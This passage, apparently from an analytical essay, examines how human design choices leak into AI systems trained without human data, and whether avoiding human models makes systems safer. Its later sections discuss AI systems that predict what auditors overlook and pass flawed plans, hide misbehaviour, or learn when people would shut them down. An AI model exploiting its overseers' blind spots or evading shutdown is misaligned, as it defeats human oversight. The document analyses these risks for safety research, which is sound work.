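The best evidence that variety can overcome a generator's limits comes from XLand. Stooke and colleagues wrote 42 test tasks by hand, including some that the training generator could rarely or never produce. In one task, the agent had to get near a pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp, although the training worlds always had a way up. The agent threw objects around until a slab came to rest against the upper floor, then froze the slab in place and walked up it.

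This is impressive, but it is a single example, and Stooke and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may throw things around when it has no better option. The agent had also already encountered the slab, the freezing gadget and the physics in training, so it combined known parts in a new way but did not have to cope with an unknown one.

Shen and colleagues measured what happens as problems become less like those in training. Their model trained on three families of problems, and they tested it on new examples from these and on eight other families:

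| Test problems | Average gain in score |
|---|---|
| New examples from the training families | 0.56 |
| Other optimisation problems | 0.63 |
| Problems with a different structure or less access to information | 0.16 to 0.24 |

The skills carried over completely to other optimisation problems but only partly to more distant ones. Lower gains don't always mean worse transfer, since a model that starts with a higher score has less room to improve. The same model also ran a simulated online shop for a year, in an environment that Shen and colleagues had not generated for its training. Over five runs each, its average final balance was 3.4 times that of the untrained version. This result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about learners without human data because some of the model's flexibility may come from its earlier training on text.

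Varying a feature across training worlds makes an agent less dependent on any one version of it. An XLand agent that meets millions of landscapes gains little by memorising one, and varied friction kept OpenAI's robot hand from depending on a single value. But an agent can still rely on any feature that is the same in every world. In XLand, a frozen object always thaws after five seconds, and every goal uses the same four relations. Generating more worlds the same way can strengthen an agent's reliance on these constants but cannot reduce it.

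Researchers could measure the designers' influence by training identical learners in worlds from two generators with different building blocks, then testing both learners in a separate world. If the learners became more alike as they trained in more worlds, variety would be reducing that influence. If the difference between them levelled off, the remaining difference would measure the effect of what the designers had fixed.

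## Selection, tuning and testing as channels of human judgment

Developers rarely keep the first system they train. They run, inspect, adjust and select systems in a cycle called the outer loop. They never have to show a system an example, but their judgments of earlier runs influence the one they publish.

Silver and colleagues report decisions of this kind throughout AlphaGo Zero's development:

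| Decision | What happened with AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|
| Architecture | The team adapted a network from image recognition |
| Training settings | The team chose values to suit that type of network |
| Search settings | A program optimised them, and did so again for the larger run |
| Restarts | After a preliminary run, the team trained two versions from random parameters |
| Stopping point | About 3 days for one run and 40 for the other |
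| Which network counts | The best so far, until another beats it in over 55% of 400 games |
| Which test counts | Matches and a tournament against earlier Go programs |

The paper describes the training as running "without human intervention". That is accurate for each run, but people set up the run beforehand, including the rule for replacing the best network. The rule's 55% threshold reflects a judgment about how much luck to allow. Over 400 games, a new network that is only as strong as the old one will pass it about one time in fifty.

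### How AlphaGo Zero got its search settings

The search settings control such things as how much the program explores. DeepMind chose them with Bayesian optimisation, in which a program estimates the win rate for every combination of settings and keeps track of how uncertain each estimate is. It then tries the combination with the highest value of

expected improvement = average of max(win rate − best win rate so far, 0)

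Suppose the best combination so far wins 55% of its games. A new one that is equally likely to win 50% or 62% has an expected improvement of 3.5 points, since half the time it gains 7 points and otherwise it gains nothing. One that is certain to win 56% has an expected improvement of 1 point, so the program tries the uncertain one first.

DeepMind tuned AlphaGo Zero's search settings using a network from a preliminary run, then tuned them again before the 40-day run using the network from the 3-day run. The larger system used in the 40-day run therefore started with random network parameters but with search settings already tuned for a trained Go network.

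*Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives more detail about how DeepMind routinely used the method to tune the earlier AlphaGo. Each tuning task covered 3 to 10 settings, and the method could find a good combination within a few hundred attempts, each tested over 50 games. Before the match with Lee Sedol, tuning the search raised the win rate against the untuned version from 50% to 63.2% in one design round and 64.4% in another, or about 100 Elo points each time. One round of tuning added 300 Elo points to a fast version that generated training games.

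People stayed involved in tuning AlphaGo, even though a program chose the parameter values. One formula set how much weight AlphaGo gave to rollouts compared with its network. A plot showed that all the good combinations of values weighted the two nearly equally around move 150, so the researchers rewrote the formula around that move, which made it easier to tune.

The results also passed from one version to the next. As the design progressed, the tuning program relied less and less on rollouts, and Chen and colleagues write that this eventually led the team to abandon them in AlphaGo Zero. The AlphaGo of that time had learned from human games, so human data had some influence on the design of a program that trained without any. The influence was small and concerned how to evaluate Go positions. The settings don't seem to have been narrowly about Go either, since according to the textbook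 *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaZero used the same set. (The exploration noise was an exception.)

### How many bits a choice can carry

One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picking one of eight finished systems takes three such questions, each of which halves the number left. In general,

information passed on by choosing one of *n* candidates ≤ log₂ *n* bits

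The developer can affect the result only by choosing which of *n* existing candidates to keep. Choosing the best of 1,024 runs therefore conveys at most 10 bits of the developer's judgment. One recorded human move in Go can convey up to about 8 bits, because a player chooses from around 250 legal moves, and a database of human games contains millions of moves.

The information added by selection accumulates over repeated rounds. A developer who picks one of 32 candidates in each of twenty rounds adds at most 20 × 5 = 100 bits. The checkers program Blondie24 evolved over 840 generations, with 15 of 30 networks kept each time. There are about 155 million ways to choose 15 networks from 30, which makes 27.2 bits per generation and almost 23,000 in total. Nearly all of these bits came from the results of games, because Chellapilla and Fogel chose only how many points each result was worth and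 then kept the networks with the highest scores.

Bayesian optimisation needs a different calculation, because each result influences what the program tries next. A match of fifty games without draws has 51 possible win counts, so its result carries at most 5.7 bits, and 300 attempts could feed back about 1,700 bits. But the process produces at most ten numbers, which hold only 50 bits if differences smaller than one part in 32 don't matter. Again, most of this is information about what wins at Go.

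A few bits can still make a large difference, because the chosen system comes with everything it learned in training. Suppose a company trains 1,024 walking robots that all walk equally well, and about one run in 1,024 produces a gait that people find friendly. The company then has a 63% chance of getting at least one such robot. If someone notices and picks it, every robot the company sells will walk that way. The choice carried at most 10 bits and didn't specify any joint angles.

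Choosing among *n* independent runs can make a behaviour at most *n* times as likely as it was in a single run. If a designer picks the best of a thousand runs, a gait that appears once in a billion runs has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of being in the final robot. Repeated selection can overcome this limit if each round starts with altered copies of the last winner. The same arithmetic applies when developers keep the systems whose outputs happen to fool auditors.

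An outsider needs *n* to calculate the bound. If a paper reports one successful run but not the number of failed or discarded runs, readers cannot tell how much selection contributed.

### How far results depend on settings and luck

In the 2010s, reinforcement learning papers often gave little information about this. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, tested how much published comparisons depended on such details. One task was Hopper, in which a simulated one-legged robot learns to hop. They compared two popular algorithms, PPO and DDPG, with different sizes of network for choosing actions:

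| Network layers | PPO's score | DDPG's score |
|---|---|---|
| 64 and 64 units | 2,790 | 1,632 |
| 400 and 300 units | 61 | 1,419 |

PPO performs best by a wide margin with the small network and fails with the large one. Henderson and colleagues kept the other settings at their defaults and note that PPO may need further adjustments to work with a large network. Someone who knew this would get a better result from the same algorithm, so the score partly depends on the experience of the person who ran it.

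They also trained an algorithm ten times with identical settings except for the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the average learning curves looked like those of two different algorithms, and the difference between them was significant on a standard statistical test (*p* = 0.0016). Yet according to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper they reviewed had used five seeds or fewer.

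Some papers reported only the best few of several runs. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs averages about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, even though the algorithm is no better. *Let's Play Again* (2019) warns that researchers can easily make this mistake without realising it when they select and report seeds.

A much larger study suggests that settings usually matter more than seeds. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, trained 162,864 systems with ten algorithms on 114 sets of recorded behaviour. Scores varied more between settings than between seeds in 92% of 731 combinations of algorithm and recordings, or 83% without outliers. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal, so tuning matters most for avoiding bad settings. On continuous control tasks, most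 of the improvement from tuning came within 25 to 50 attempts.

These systems learned from fixed recordings, some of them made by people, so the percentages may differ for self-play. Such findings also cast little doubt on AlphaGo Zero's main result, because a lucky seed is unlikely to explain winning 100 games to 0. They matter more for close comparisons, such as whether one piece of built-in structure helps slightly more than another.

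The choice of tests can also decide a close comparison. Omi and colleagues drew 8,000 random benchmarks of 10 to 20 tasks from their 57 continuous control tasks. On benchmarks of 10 to 15 tasks, the winner differed from the full-set winner 21% to 25% of the time. They also searched the 8,000 benchmarks and found that each of three algorithms won some of them by a clear margin. Picking one of 8,000 benchmarks carries only 13 bits of information, but it can change which algorithm looks best and therefore which one other developers adopt.

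### What the makers of a test assume

A test can influence a system without being used to train it. If developers keep the designs that score well, their systems will gradually come to suit the test and reflect what its makers thought worth measuring. For many years, the most influential test in reinforcement learning was a suite of games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. People had designed these games to entertain players with human eyes, reflexes and patience.

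Researchers then made many decisions of their own in turning the games into a test. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, traces several of them, many of which date from the 2015 paper on DQN, DeepMind's Atari program:

- The system usually chooses an action once every four frames, and the console repeats it in between.
- Many systems treat every reward above 1 as 1, so they can't tell a gain of 1 point from a gain of 1,000.
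- Pong and Breakout originally used a paddle that turned smoothly, but the test offers only separate moves to the left or right.
- Losing a life ends the attempt by default in some software packages but not in others.
- A standard run lasts 200 million frames, while a popular shorter test allows 400,000, or just under two hours of play.

Castro shows that changing how often DQN acts, which moves it can make or what happens when it loses a life can greatly change its scores. The ranking of DQN and a later program, Rainbow, can also change a lot with the choice of games.

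Researchers make further assumptions when they choose how to combine scores. MuZero's headline Atari result was a median, which isn't affected by how badly a system does in its worst games. MuZero's zero in Montezuma's Revenge therefore lowered that result no more than a score just below the median would have. A researcher who cared most about exploration, which that game requires, might have used the lowest score instead and ranked the same systems differently.

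Atari's assumptions about ability are mostly unstated, but François Chollet, who introduced the first ARC-AGI tasks in 2019, stated his. In these tasks, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns, so he tried to design tasks that require only what psychologists call core knowledge, which people have from birth or acquire very early. His list included the persistence of objects, goal-directed behaviour, counting, and simple geometry such as symmetry.

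A task might show a blue shape that slides until it touches a red one. A person sees two objects straight away, but a system trained only in worlds without objects would have to discover the idea of an object from a few examples. It could fail even if it were very good at learning other things. Much of core knowledge describes the physical world as well as human minds, so a robot might acquire some of it without any contact with people. But the choice of these ideas over others as the background for a test of intelligence came from research on human beings.

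### Letting a program discover the learning rule

Developers can also automate part of the outer loop. AlphaGo's tuning program could only adjust numbers in an algorithm that people had written, but DiscoRL, which DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2025, learns the rule by which other systems learn. In terms of Marcus's formula, part of the innate algorithm is then itself learned from experience.

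In an earlier version, described in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) let a program discover both what a learner should predict and how it should learn from its predictions. The program used only toy environments, but the rule it found could also train systems to reasonable scores in Atari games.

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, describe how the newer method works:

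1. A neural network, the meta-network, starts with random parameters. It receives a learner's predictions and rewards, and determines how the learner should change.
2. Many learners practise in different games, all using the same meta-network.
3. The program measures how well they do and calculates how a small change to the meta-network would have improved their results.
4. It makes that change and repeats the process. Afterwards, it fixes the meta-network, which can then train new learners in other games.

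Ordinary reinforcement learners predict quantities that people have defined, such as the total future reward from an action. DiscoRL's learners also output predictions with no assigned meaning, and the meta-network learns how to use them. Some came to signal large rewards in the near future or how varied the learner's choices were about to become, although nobody had specified that these would be useful.

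The first rule, Disco57, was learned from 57 Atari games and also worked in two collections not used in its training, ProcGen and DMLab-30. DeepMind then added these collections to the training set to produce Disco103, and tested both rules on three more games: Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. Oh and colleagues report that the discovered rules matched or beat the best existing algorithms on several demanding benchmarks.

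The comparisons again depend on settings. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, tested Disco103 on Catch, a simple game in which a paddle must catch a falling ball. When the left and right controls were swapped partway through, Disco103 seemed to recover much better than DQN, leading by 0.52 on a normalised score. But the two had been learning from different amounts of stored experience, and when Luo gave both the same storage capacity, DQN led by 0.09.

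People still made important choices in DiscoRL. They decided what the meta-network could receive and produce, and kept predefined meanings for some predictions. They also chose the 103 games and treated higher scores in them as the sign of a better rule. The log₂ *n* bound gives little reassurance here, because the program adjusts one rule continuously, over billions of steps in games that people designed, rather than picking from a list of finished rules. The rule also became stronger as DeepMind added more games and more varied ones, so its quality depends on the games people supply.

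Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, tried to remove the human-designed games. He repeated the procedure on a smaller scale with 16 artificial games, in which neural networks with random parameters determined the rewards and what happened after each action. The resulting rule, GREMLIN, then trained new learners on six games that people had designed. These are the average scores after 4 million steps (higher is better, including for negative numbers):

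| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

GREMLIN beat the untrained rule in all six games, so a program can discover something useful about learning without using games that people designed for players. It did not beat DQN in any of them, and it beat Disco103 only in Breakout. These weaker results could be due to the artificial games or the much smaller amount of training. The test also suited Disco103 poorly, because DeepMind had developed it with larger networks that learned from images, whereas Gaspard used small networks that read the console's memory.

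Human judgment also shaped the artificial games. Each had four actions and lasted 128 steps, and half of the reward depended on agreeing with a randomly generated strategy at every step. Gaspard also kept only games in which Double DQN, a human-designed algorithm, learned to beat simple patterns of actions. A game that required a way of learning nobody had thought of would probably have failed this screening, so GREMLIN would never have trained on it.

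## Knowledge of a task and knowledge of human minds

Human choices like those behind DiscoRL and GREMLIN may give a system information about its task, leave traces of its makers that it can't interpret, or help it predict people. A single rule or number can have more than one of these effects, so researchers need to test for each effect separately.

### Definitions and tests

Task knowledge is information that helps with a task and would be equally useful if no humans existed but the rules and rewards stayed the same. For example, a Go program's knowledge of how to save a group of stones is task knowledge because the program would need it just as much without people.

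A trace of human origin is anything in a system or its design from which a sufficiently well-informed observer could learn something about people. The fifty-move rule in chess is a trace because a historian might infer from it that players have limited patience, even if no chess program could make that inference.

A representation inside a system counts as a human model if the system uses it to predict what people believe, want, approve of or do. A chatbot that guesses what a user means by a vague request has such a model. Its guesses may be helpful, but they aren't task knowledge, because without people there would be nothing to guess.

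In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant call for more work on AI systems without human models, partly because people could check such systems more independently. They list "implicit human models" among the obstacles, since even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever designed them. This information is better described as a trace than as a model, because a system can solve a puzzle without making any prediction about its designer.

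### Five hard cases

| Case | Useful without people? | Information about people? | Used to predict people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Komi in Go | Yes | A little | No |
| Gran Turismo Sophy's collision penalties | Yes, if the reward stays the same | Yes, about fair driving | Not necessarily |
| A simulated human body | Yes, for controlling that body | Yes, about anatomy | Possibly, if the system later meets people |
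| The name of a lemma | No | Yes | Only if the system has learned from human text |
| Self-play opponents that bluff | Yes | No | No |

A Go program has to know how many points it needs to win, regardless of who chose the komi. Sophy's case is less clear because its penalties roughly summarise the judgments of racing stewards. Researchers could collect incidents in which the penalties differ from the stewards' verdicts. If Sophy's internal states predicted the verdicts in those cases, it would have learned something about the stewards as well as the penalty formula.

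The simulated body is the hardest case. A program that learns to walk with a human body has to learn how long its legs are and how far its knees bend. At first it uses this knowledge only to control itself. If it later worked near people, the same knowledge could help it predict how far someone can reach or when they will lose their balance. It would then have a partial model of humans, which covers what people can do but not what they want.

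A lemma's name helps only theorem provers that learned from human text, such as AlphaProof. But a historian could use the name to learn which mathematicians their colleagues honoured.

Much of bluffing in poker is arithmetic and requires no knowledge of human psychology. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and a player bets 100 more. The opponent can pay 100 for a chance to win 200, so calling breaks even if one such bet in three is a bluff. The opponent profits by always calling if the player bluffs more often than that, and can safely fold if the player bluffs less often. This ratio depends only on the size of the bet relative to the pot, and a program can find it by playing against copies of itself. But self-play provides no evidence that people call too often when they are losing, so the program would need a model of human players to know this.

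### A limit on what can get through

Let *H* stand for facts about people, *D* for the complete design of a system, and *W* for the trained system. If *W* depends on *H* only through *D* and chance, then

I(*W*;*H*) ≤ I(*D*;*H*) ≤ Ent(*D*)

Ent(*D*), usually written H(*D*), is the entropy of the design. It measures, in bits, how uncertain someone would be about the design before seeing it, given all the designs people might have produced. I(*D*;*H*) is the mutual information between the design and the facts about people, or the average number of bits by which seeing the design reduces uncertainty about those facts. It can't exceed Ent(*D*) because nobody can learn more from a design than it contains. I(*W*;*H*) is the same quantity for the trained system. It can't exceed I(*D*;*H*) because processing a message never adds information about its source, a result known as the data processing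 inequality.

Suppose people are equally likely to be patient or impatient. Impatient people put a move limit in their game 90% of the time, and patient people do so 10% of the time. The two designs are equally likely, so the entropy of the design is 1 bit. Seeing which design people chose gives 0.53 bits about their patience, because the choice is an imperfect sign of it. If training also fails in one run out of five, so that the system plays as if the opposite rule applied, its play gives only 0.17 bits about their patience.

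For the bound to hold, the design has to include every decision people made, even which training runs they kept. The bound stops applying once the system reads human text, watches people or receives their feedback, because facts about people can then reach the system without going through the design.

File sizes give a rough ceiling for Ent(*D*), because no encoding of designs can use fewer bits on average than their entropy. A page of Go rules with 2,000 characters takes 16,000 bits at 8 bits per character. Mathlib's nearly two million lines, at an average of 40 characters each, take about 640 million bits, or 40,000 times as much. A physics engine with 200,000 lines of the same length would take 64 million bits. Compression would shrink all three, and a complete Go program also needs code for its network and search.

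The ceiling for Go rules is low enough to be informative, since a page can't describe human psychology in any detail. The ceiling for Mathlib is much less reassuring because it allows as much text as a hundred long novels. Most of Mathlib's bits describe mathematics rather than people, so I(*D*;*H*) is probably far below the ceiling, but the file size doesn't show how far.

### What the bound leaves out

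Some bits of information are much more useful than others. One bit can record whether people tend to believe confident statements, and that bit might help a system deceive someone more than a million bits about the shape of human ears would. A low upper bound on a system's information about people therefore rules out detailed knowledge of them but not dangerous knowledge.

Mutual information also measures only facts that could have been otherwise. Suppose every possible designer would switch off a machine that ruined their plans. A system that worked this out would have gained no information about people in particular, but it could still use the conclusion to predict them. Similarly, a program can learn about bargaining and threats from copies of itself, and some of what it learns will work on people, to the extent that they are rational.

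The bound also does not account for what a system can achieve by computing. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that standard information theory seems to imply that AlphaZero learned almost nothing, because simple rules and a simple algorithm produced everything it knows. They attribute this to the assumption that observers have unlimited computing power. They propose another measure, epiplexity, which is roughly the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. Computation can increase epiplexity.

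They illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life, in which a simple rule turns the cells of a grid on and off. Patterns called gliders travel across the grid, although they aren't part of the rule. An observer with enough computing power can predict the grid by applying the rule repeatedly, but one with less has to learn about gliders. Similarly, a system with a few facts about people might work out many consequences of those facts. The bound limits how well the system can tell different possible kinds of people apart, but not how far it can reason about the kinds that fit its evidence.

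### "That Alien Message"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2008 that people take too much comfort from such limits. His story *That Alien Message* is set in a world where the average IQ is 140 by our standards. Stars begin to flicker, sending one bit per second. After about seven weeks, people have received 4,194,304 bits, which form a grid. Further grids arrive every ten years, and physicists work out that they show objects moving in five-dimensional space.

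Much later, some of the objects use tentacles to make signs, to try to teach people the word for "rock". People study the aliens' psychology, persuade them to provide internet access, and trick one of them into mixing chemicals that assemble into tiny machines. This takes half a billion years on Earth but only three days for the aliens. The people in the story represent an AI that thinks much faster than its makers.

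Yudkowsky accepts that one bit can't, on average, eliminate more than half of the remaining possibilities, and that it reveals nothing about a quantity it isn't correlated with. But he argues that the limit on what can be inferred from data is far higher than people imagine. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. The aliens' first grid is about 260 times as long as a page of Go rules, but Mathlib is about 150 times as long as the grid, so the argument can't be dismissed on the grounds that real designs are too short.

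A stronger objection is that the people in the story already know calculus, geometry and evolutionary psychology, and know from their own lives what it is like to want something. AlphaZero started with random parameters and encountered only a board game. Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner could do without this background, because it considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to simpler ones, a method called Solomonoff induction. But Solomonoff induction would require unlimited computing power.

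Real programs may instead rely on hints from their designers. In the LessWrong discussion *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, a commenter objected that programmers had told a program for finding physical laws to look for conserved quantities, and had picked a situation because this hint would help there. Someone who appears to be Yudkowsky agreed in a reply that the program did not support his claim about superintelligence.

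A computational physicist who writes as titotal argues that reasoning also can't replace missing observations. Two apples attract each other with a force billions of times weaker than a gentle breeze, so a webcam video gives no sign of the attraction. To illustrate the argument, titotal showed pictures of an apple and some grass, then revealed that they were generated by programs that included neither Newton's law of gravity nor general relativity. An AI system that trains in a simulator has similarly limited observations. But this gives less assurance that the system won't learn about people than that it won't learn about physics, since people wrote the simulator.

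The story also gives its characters much better evidence about alien minds than data-free training provides about human ones. They learn most of the aliens' psychology by watching and talking to them, which for an AI system would mean human data and conversation. People can tell from the lessons alone, though, that the aliens have underestimated them, because the lessons are so easy. An AI system might draw a similar conclusion about its designers from a very easy curriculum, but only if it had some idea that designers existed.

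A chess program would also need a reason to learn about people. In the story, almost everyone capable of studying the message does so, because flickering stars are an obvious sign that someone else exists. A chess program encounters no such sign and gets no reward for explaining one. A system that acts among people could develop a motive. Wichers (2020) argues in *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* that even an agent with the wrong goals would have to understand human values to work out when people would shut it down. This might apply to a household robot that could plan far ahead, but not to AlphaZero.

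Training may also not require a network to find the deeper explanation. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted them accurately. They then trained it further on a few examples of the gravitational force on each planet. This should have been easy if it had learned Newton's laws, but the forces it predicted were badly wrong, and they fitted a different, meaningless formula depending on which data the researchers used. Newton's law had generated every orbit in training, yet the network could predict orbits without it. A game program has even less need to learn about its designers, because they influence the next move much less directly than Newton's law determines an orbit.

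However, a small change in design can reverse such a result. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that the original encoding had cut each coordinate into 7,000 pieces, so the network had to learn which positions were close together. They used continuous coordinates on a simpler set of orbits and added noise during training to keep errors from building up. A network that could use a long history of positions fitted ellipses, as Kepler had, but one restricted to the most recent positions came to represent Newton's forces, although nobody had given it a formula for gravity. Vafa and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that networks don't automatically infer the causes of their data, but weak evidence that they are unable to do so.

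### Preferences in the state of a room

A program can learn about people from very little evidence if its designers supply the right assumptions. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes an imaginary robot that enters a room where a woman named Alice has been living. An intact vase stands in the middle of the room, where she could easily have knocked it over. The robot can infer that she probably cares about the vase, without ever having seen her act.

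Suppose there are two equally likely possibilities: Alice cares about the vase and never breaks it, or she doesn't care and has a 50% chance of breaking it each time she crosses the room. If the vase is intact after one crossing, the probability that she cares rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If it is still intact after five crossings, the probability is 32/33, or about 97%.

Shah and colleagues' algorithm does this for every past that could have led to the present state. It looks for the preferences *θ* that make the observed state *s*₀ most likely:

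*p*(*s*₀ | *θ*) = Σ *p*(past, *s*₀ | *θ*)

The sum runs over all sequences of states and actions that end in *s*₀. In small grid worlds, the robot avoided the vase on its way to a door, although its instructions didn't mention vases. In another test, the robot had no instructions, but it saw two apples in a basket near some trees and began to harvest more. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) adds the example of a spotless carpet, from which a robot could infer that people avoid walking on it.

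The method failed when the vase was far from any route Alice would have taken, because she would have left it intact whether or not she cared about it. It succeeded when the researchers stopped telling the robot where she had started, since some of the possible routes then passed the vase. The researchers also note that the method can't detect preferences that people satisfy without acting, such as wanting oxygen in the air.

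The researchers gave the robot information about how the world worked, which features might matter, that a person had been acting there, and roughly how people choose actions. As with inverse reward design, they supplied a simple model of a person and left the robot to fill in the details. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) relaxed some of these requirements by having the system learn the features and how to reconstruct earlier actions. In MuJoCo simulations, the system could reproduce a skill from a single state produced by an expert program, but it still assumed that someone had been pursuing a goal.

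These results show that ordinary surroundings contain usable information about people, but not that a system would look for it without being told that people exist. The results matter most for deployment, because a robot trained without human data might enter a kitchen where every object is evidence of what someone wanted, and the bound on its design would no longer apply.

### How to look for a human model

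Predicting people correctly isn't enough to show that a system has a human model. A self-play Go program will often predict an expert's next move, because both are looking for good moves. The informative cases are those in which people predictably do something else, such as making a common mistake or avoiding a strong but ugly move. A good test would have three steps:

1. Collect situations in which people depart from the best action in predictable ways.
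2. Train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict these departures from the system's internal states. Compare it with probes trained on the raw input and on an otherwise identical system whose training world had fewer human choices in it.
3. Change the internal states that the probe relies on and check whether the system's own predictions or behaviour towards people change too.

The comparison in the second step is necessary because the probe itself learns from human data and might learn the pattern from that data alone. The third step is necessary because, as Vafa and colleagues point out, a probe may be able to recover several different descriptions of the world from a network's internal states, and an ordinary probe can't show which of them the network uses. Researchers have used probes to find human chess concepts inside AlphaZero, but those concepts describe positions rather than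 players.

Wichers did something close to the second step with a reinforcement learner that had no human examples. The agent collected apples in a small grid world that also contained a simulated human. If the agent took too many apples, the human became angry and started taking them back. The agent could prevent this with an electric fence, but the fence reduced its reward, so it had to predict when the human would become angry.

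Wichers trained probes on 50 examples to tell whether the simulated human was content. The scores show how often a probe would rank a randomly chosen content case above a randomly chosen discontented one, with 0.5 for guessing:

| Input to the probe | Agent loses reward when the human takes apples | Agent loses nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's internal states | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Image of the grid world | 0.80 | 0.78 |

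The agent's internal states were much more informative than the image only when the human's anger affected the agent's reward. This supports the view that training pressure matters more than the presence of information. Wichers also concludes that an agent in a world without even simulated humans won't learn human preferences. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't include such a world. The simulated human was present even when its anger didn't affect the agent's reward.

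The simulated human was also only a short piece of code that reacted to the number of missing apples. The agent's knowledge of this code would be just as useful if all real people vanished, so by the tests above it is task knowledge. That knowledge could become part of a human model only if it also helped the agent predict real people, which Wichers did not test.

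## Whether traces of human design undermine the safety case

Some safety researchers look for human models in AI systems because of a hope that rests on two premises:

1. A system that doesn't model people is less able to manipulate them, and people can audit it more reliably.
2. Data-free training produces systems that don't model people.

If both premises hold, data-free training makes a system safer in these two respects, but not in every respect. A program with no information about people could still design a bridge that collapses, or break Alice's vase because nothing in its training indicated that anyone cares about vases.

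The strong version of the second premise is that the trained system contains no information about people. The weak version is that it contains no model of people good enough to be used to manipulate them. Komi refutes the strong version, because a Go program has to use a number that people probably derived from the results of human games. But the safety case needs only the weak version, and nobody can manipulate a person with the value of komi. How far the weak version holds depends on what a system does after training as well as on how people designed it.

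### Auditing a system that can predict its auditors

To defend the first premise, Kumar and Garrabrant imagine a very capable AI system that designs public transport for a new city. Its developers first run it in isolation on made-up cities, including some outlandish ones. It produces reasonable-looking plans, with supporting arguments and measurements, and the developers must decide whether to trust it with the real city.

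People want a transport system that works well, but auditors can check only whether a plan looks good to them. Suppose half of the AI system's plans are good, and auditors approve 90% of the good plans and 10% of the bad ones. An approved plan then has a 90% chance of being good. But if the AI system can predict what auditors overlook, most of its bad plans may have faults that auditors miss. If auditors therefore approve 80% of the bad plans, an approved plan has only a 53% chance of being good, barely above the 50% chance before the audit.

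Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject. In 2026, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research raised a related concern about Anthropic's assessment of its language model Mythos Preview. If training had given the model goals that Anthropic didn't intend, the assessment would probably also be less reliable than other evidence suggests.

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that avoiding human models doesn't remove the problem entirely. When auditors reject a plan, developers will probably debug the system and try again, and over many rounds this favours systems whose faults the auditors miss. They argue that this pressure is weaker than optimisation during training, which acts far more often. In the example without a human model, 5% of plans are bad but would be approved by auditors. If developers request new plans until one passes, the chance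 of ending up with a bad plan rises to 10%. Training that directly rewarded approval over millions of attempts could raise it much further.

Ordinary programming mistakes could also do more damage in a system with a human model. A reversed sign in Samuel's checkers program would have taught it to lose, but the same mistake in a system that accurately represents what people value could make it pursue what they most want to avoid. Kumar and Garrabrant add that a misbehaving system could hide its behaviour better if it understood human psychology. If a system cares about people's values, outsiders could also try to influence it by threatening what people value. More speculatively, they suggest that a detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer, or might act as an agent with its own goals, though they consider the added risk of unwanted agents small.

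Researchers who build human models on purpose share some of these worries. *HumanLLM* (2026) describes language models that imitate human psychology, including biases and obedience to authority, and advises against using them for automated negotiation or political messaging. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes models that predict people's choices in psychology experiments. It acknowledges that they could be misused, but considers the risk limited because the experiments are abstract laboratory tasks. These are warnings, not measurements of how much a human model helps with manipulation. The first premise is plausible, but the argument for it is still mostly theoretical.

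### Distinguishing thoughts about physics from thoughts about people

Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, and Rohin Shah of DeepMind debated human models in February 2021. Shah had led the research on inferring Alice's preferences from her vase. Garrabrant said the 2019 post did not include the strongest reason for avoiding human models, which concerned people's ability to inspect a system's reasoning.

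He thought researchers might learn, with perhaps 20 years of work, to tell whether a highly capable system was thinking about physics or about people. He saw no hope of telling whether a system that modelled people was using the model legitimately or trying to manipulate them. A rule against modelling people would therefore be easier to enforce than a rule against manipulation. Shah was much more optimistic about oversight, but he agreed that it gets harder as a system's permitted behaviour comes closer to manipulation.

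Traces of human design make such a rule harder to apply. A detector that flagged any information about people would flag komi or Gran Turismo Sophy's collision penalties. In the discussion afterwards, Donald Hobson suggested discounting whatever physics and other background facts already explain. Garrabrant agreed that mutual information was the wrong test by itself, and thought the right concept might not have been invented yet. The traces therefore don't refute the weak version, but they rule out the simplest way of checking it.

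### STEM AI

In 2020, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a system of this kind called STEM AI, for science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would train it only on abstract problems from these fields and use transparency tools, which examine a system's internal workings, to check that it considered nothing else. Without a detailed model of human behaviour, it would be much less able to trick people. It could still be very valuable, for example in working out how proteins fold.

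Hubinger also described several weaknesses:

- The most capable version might still develop goals that conflict with people's, because some aims, such as gaining resources, are useful for almost any goal.
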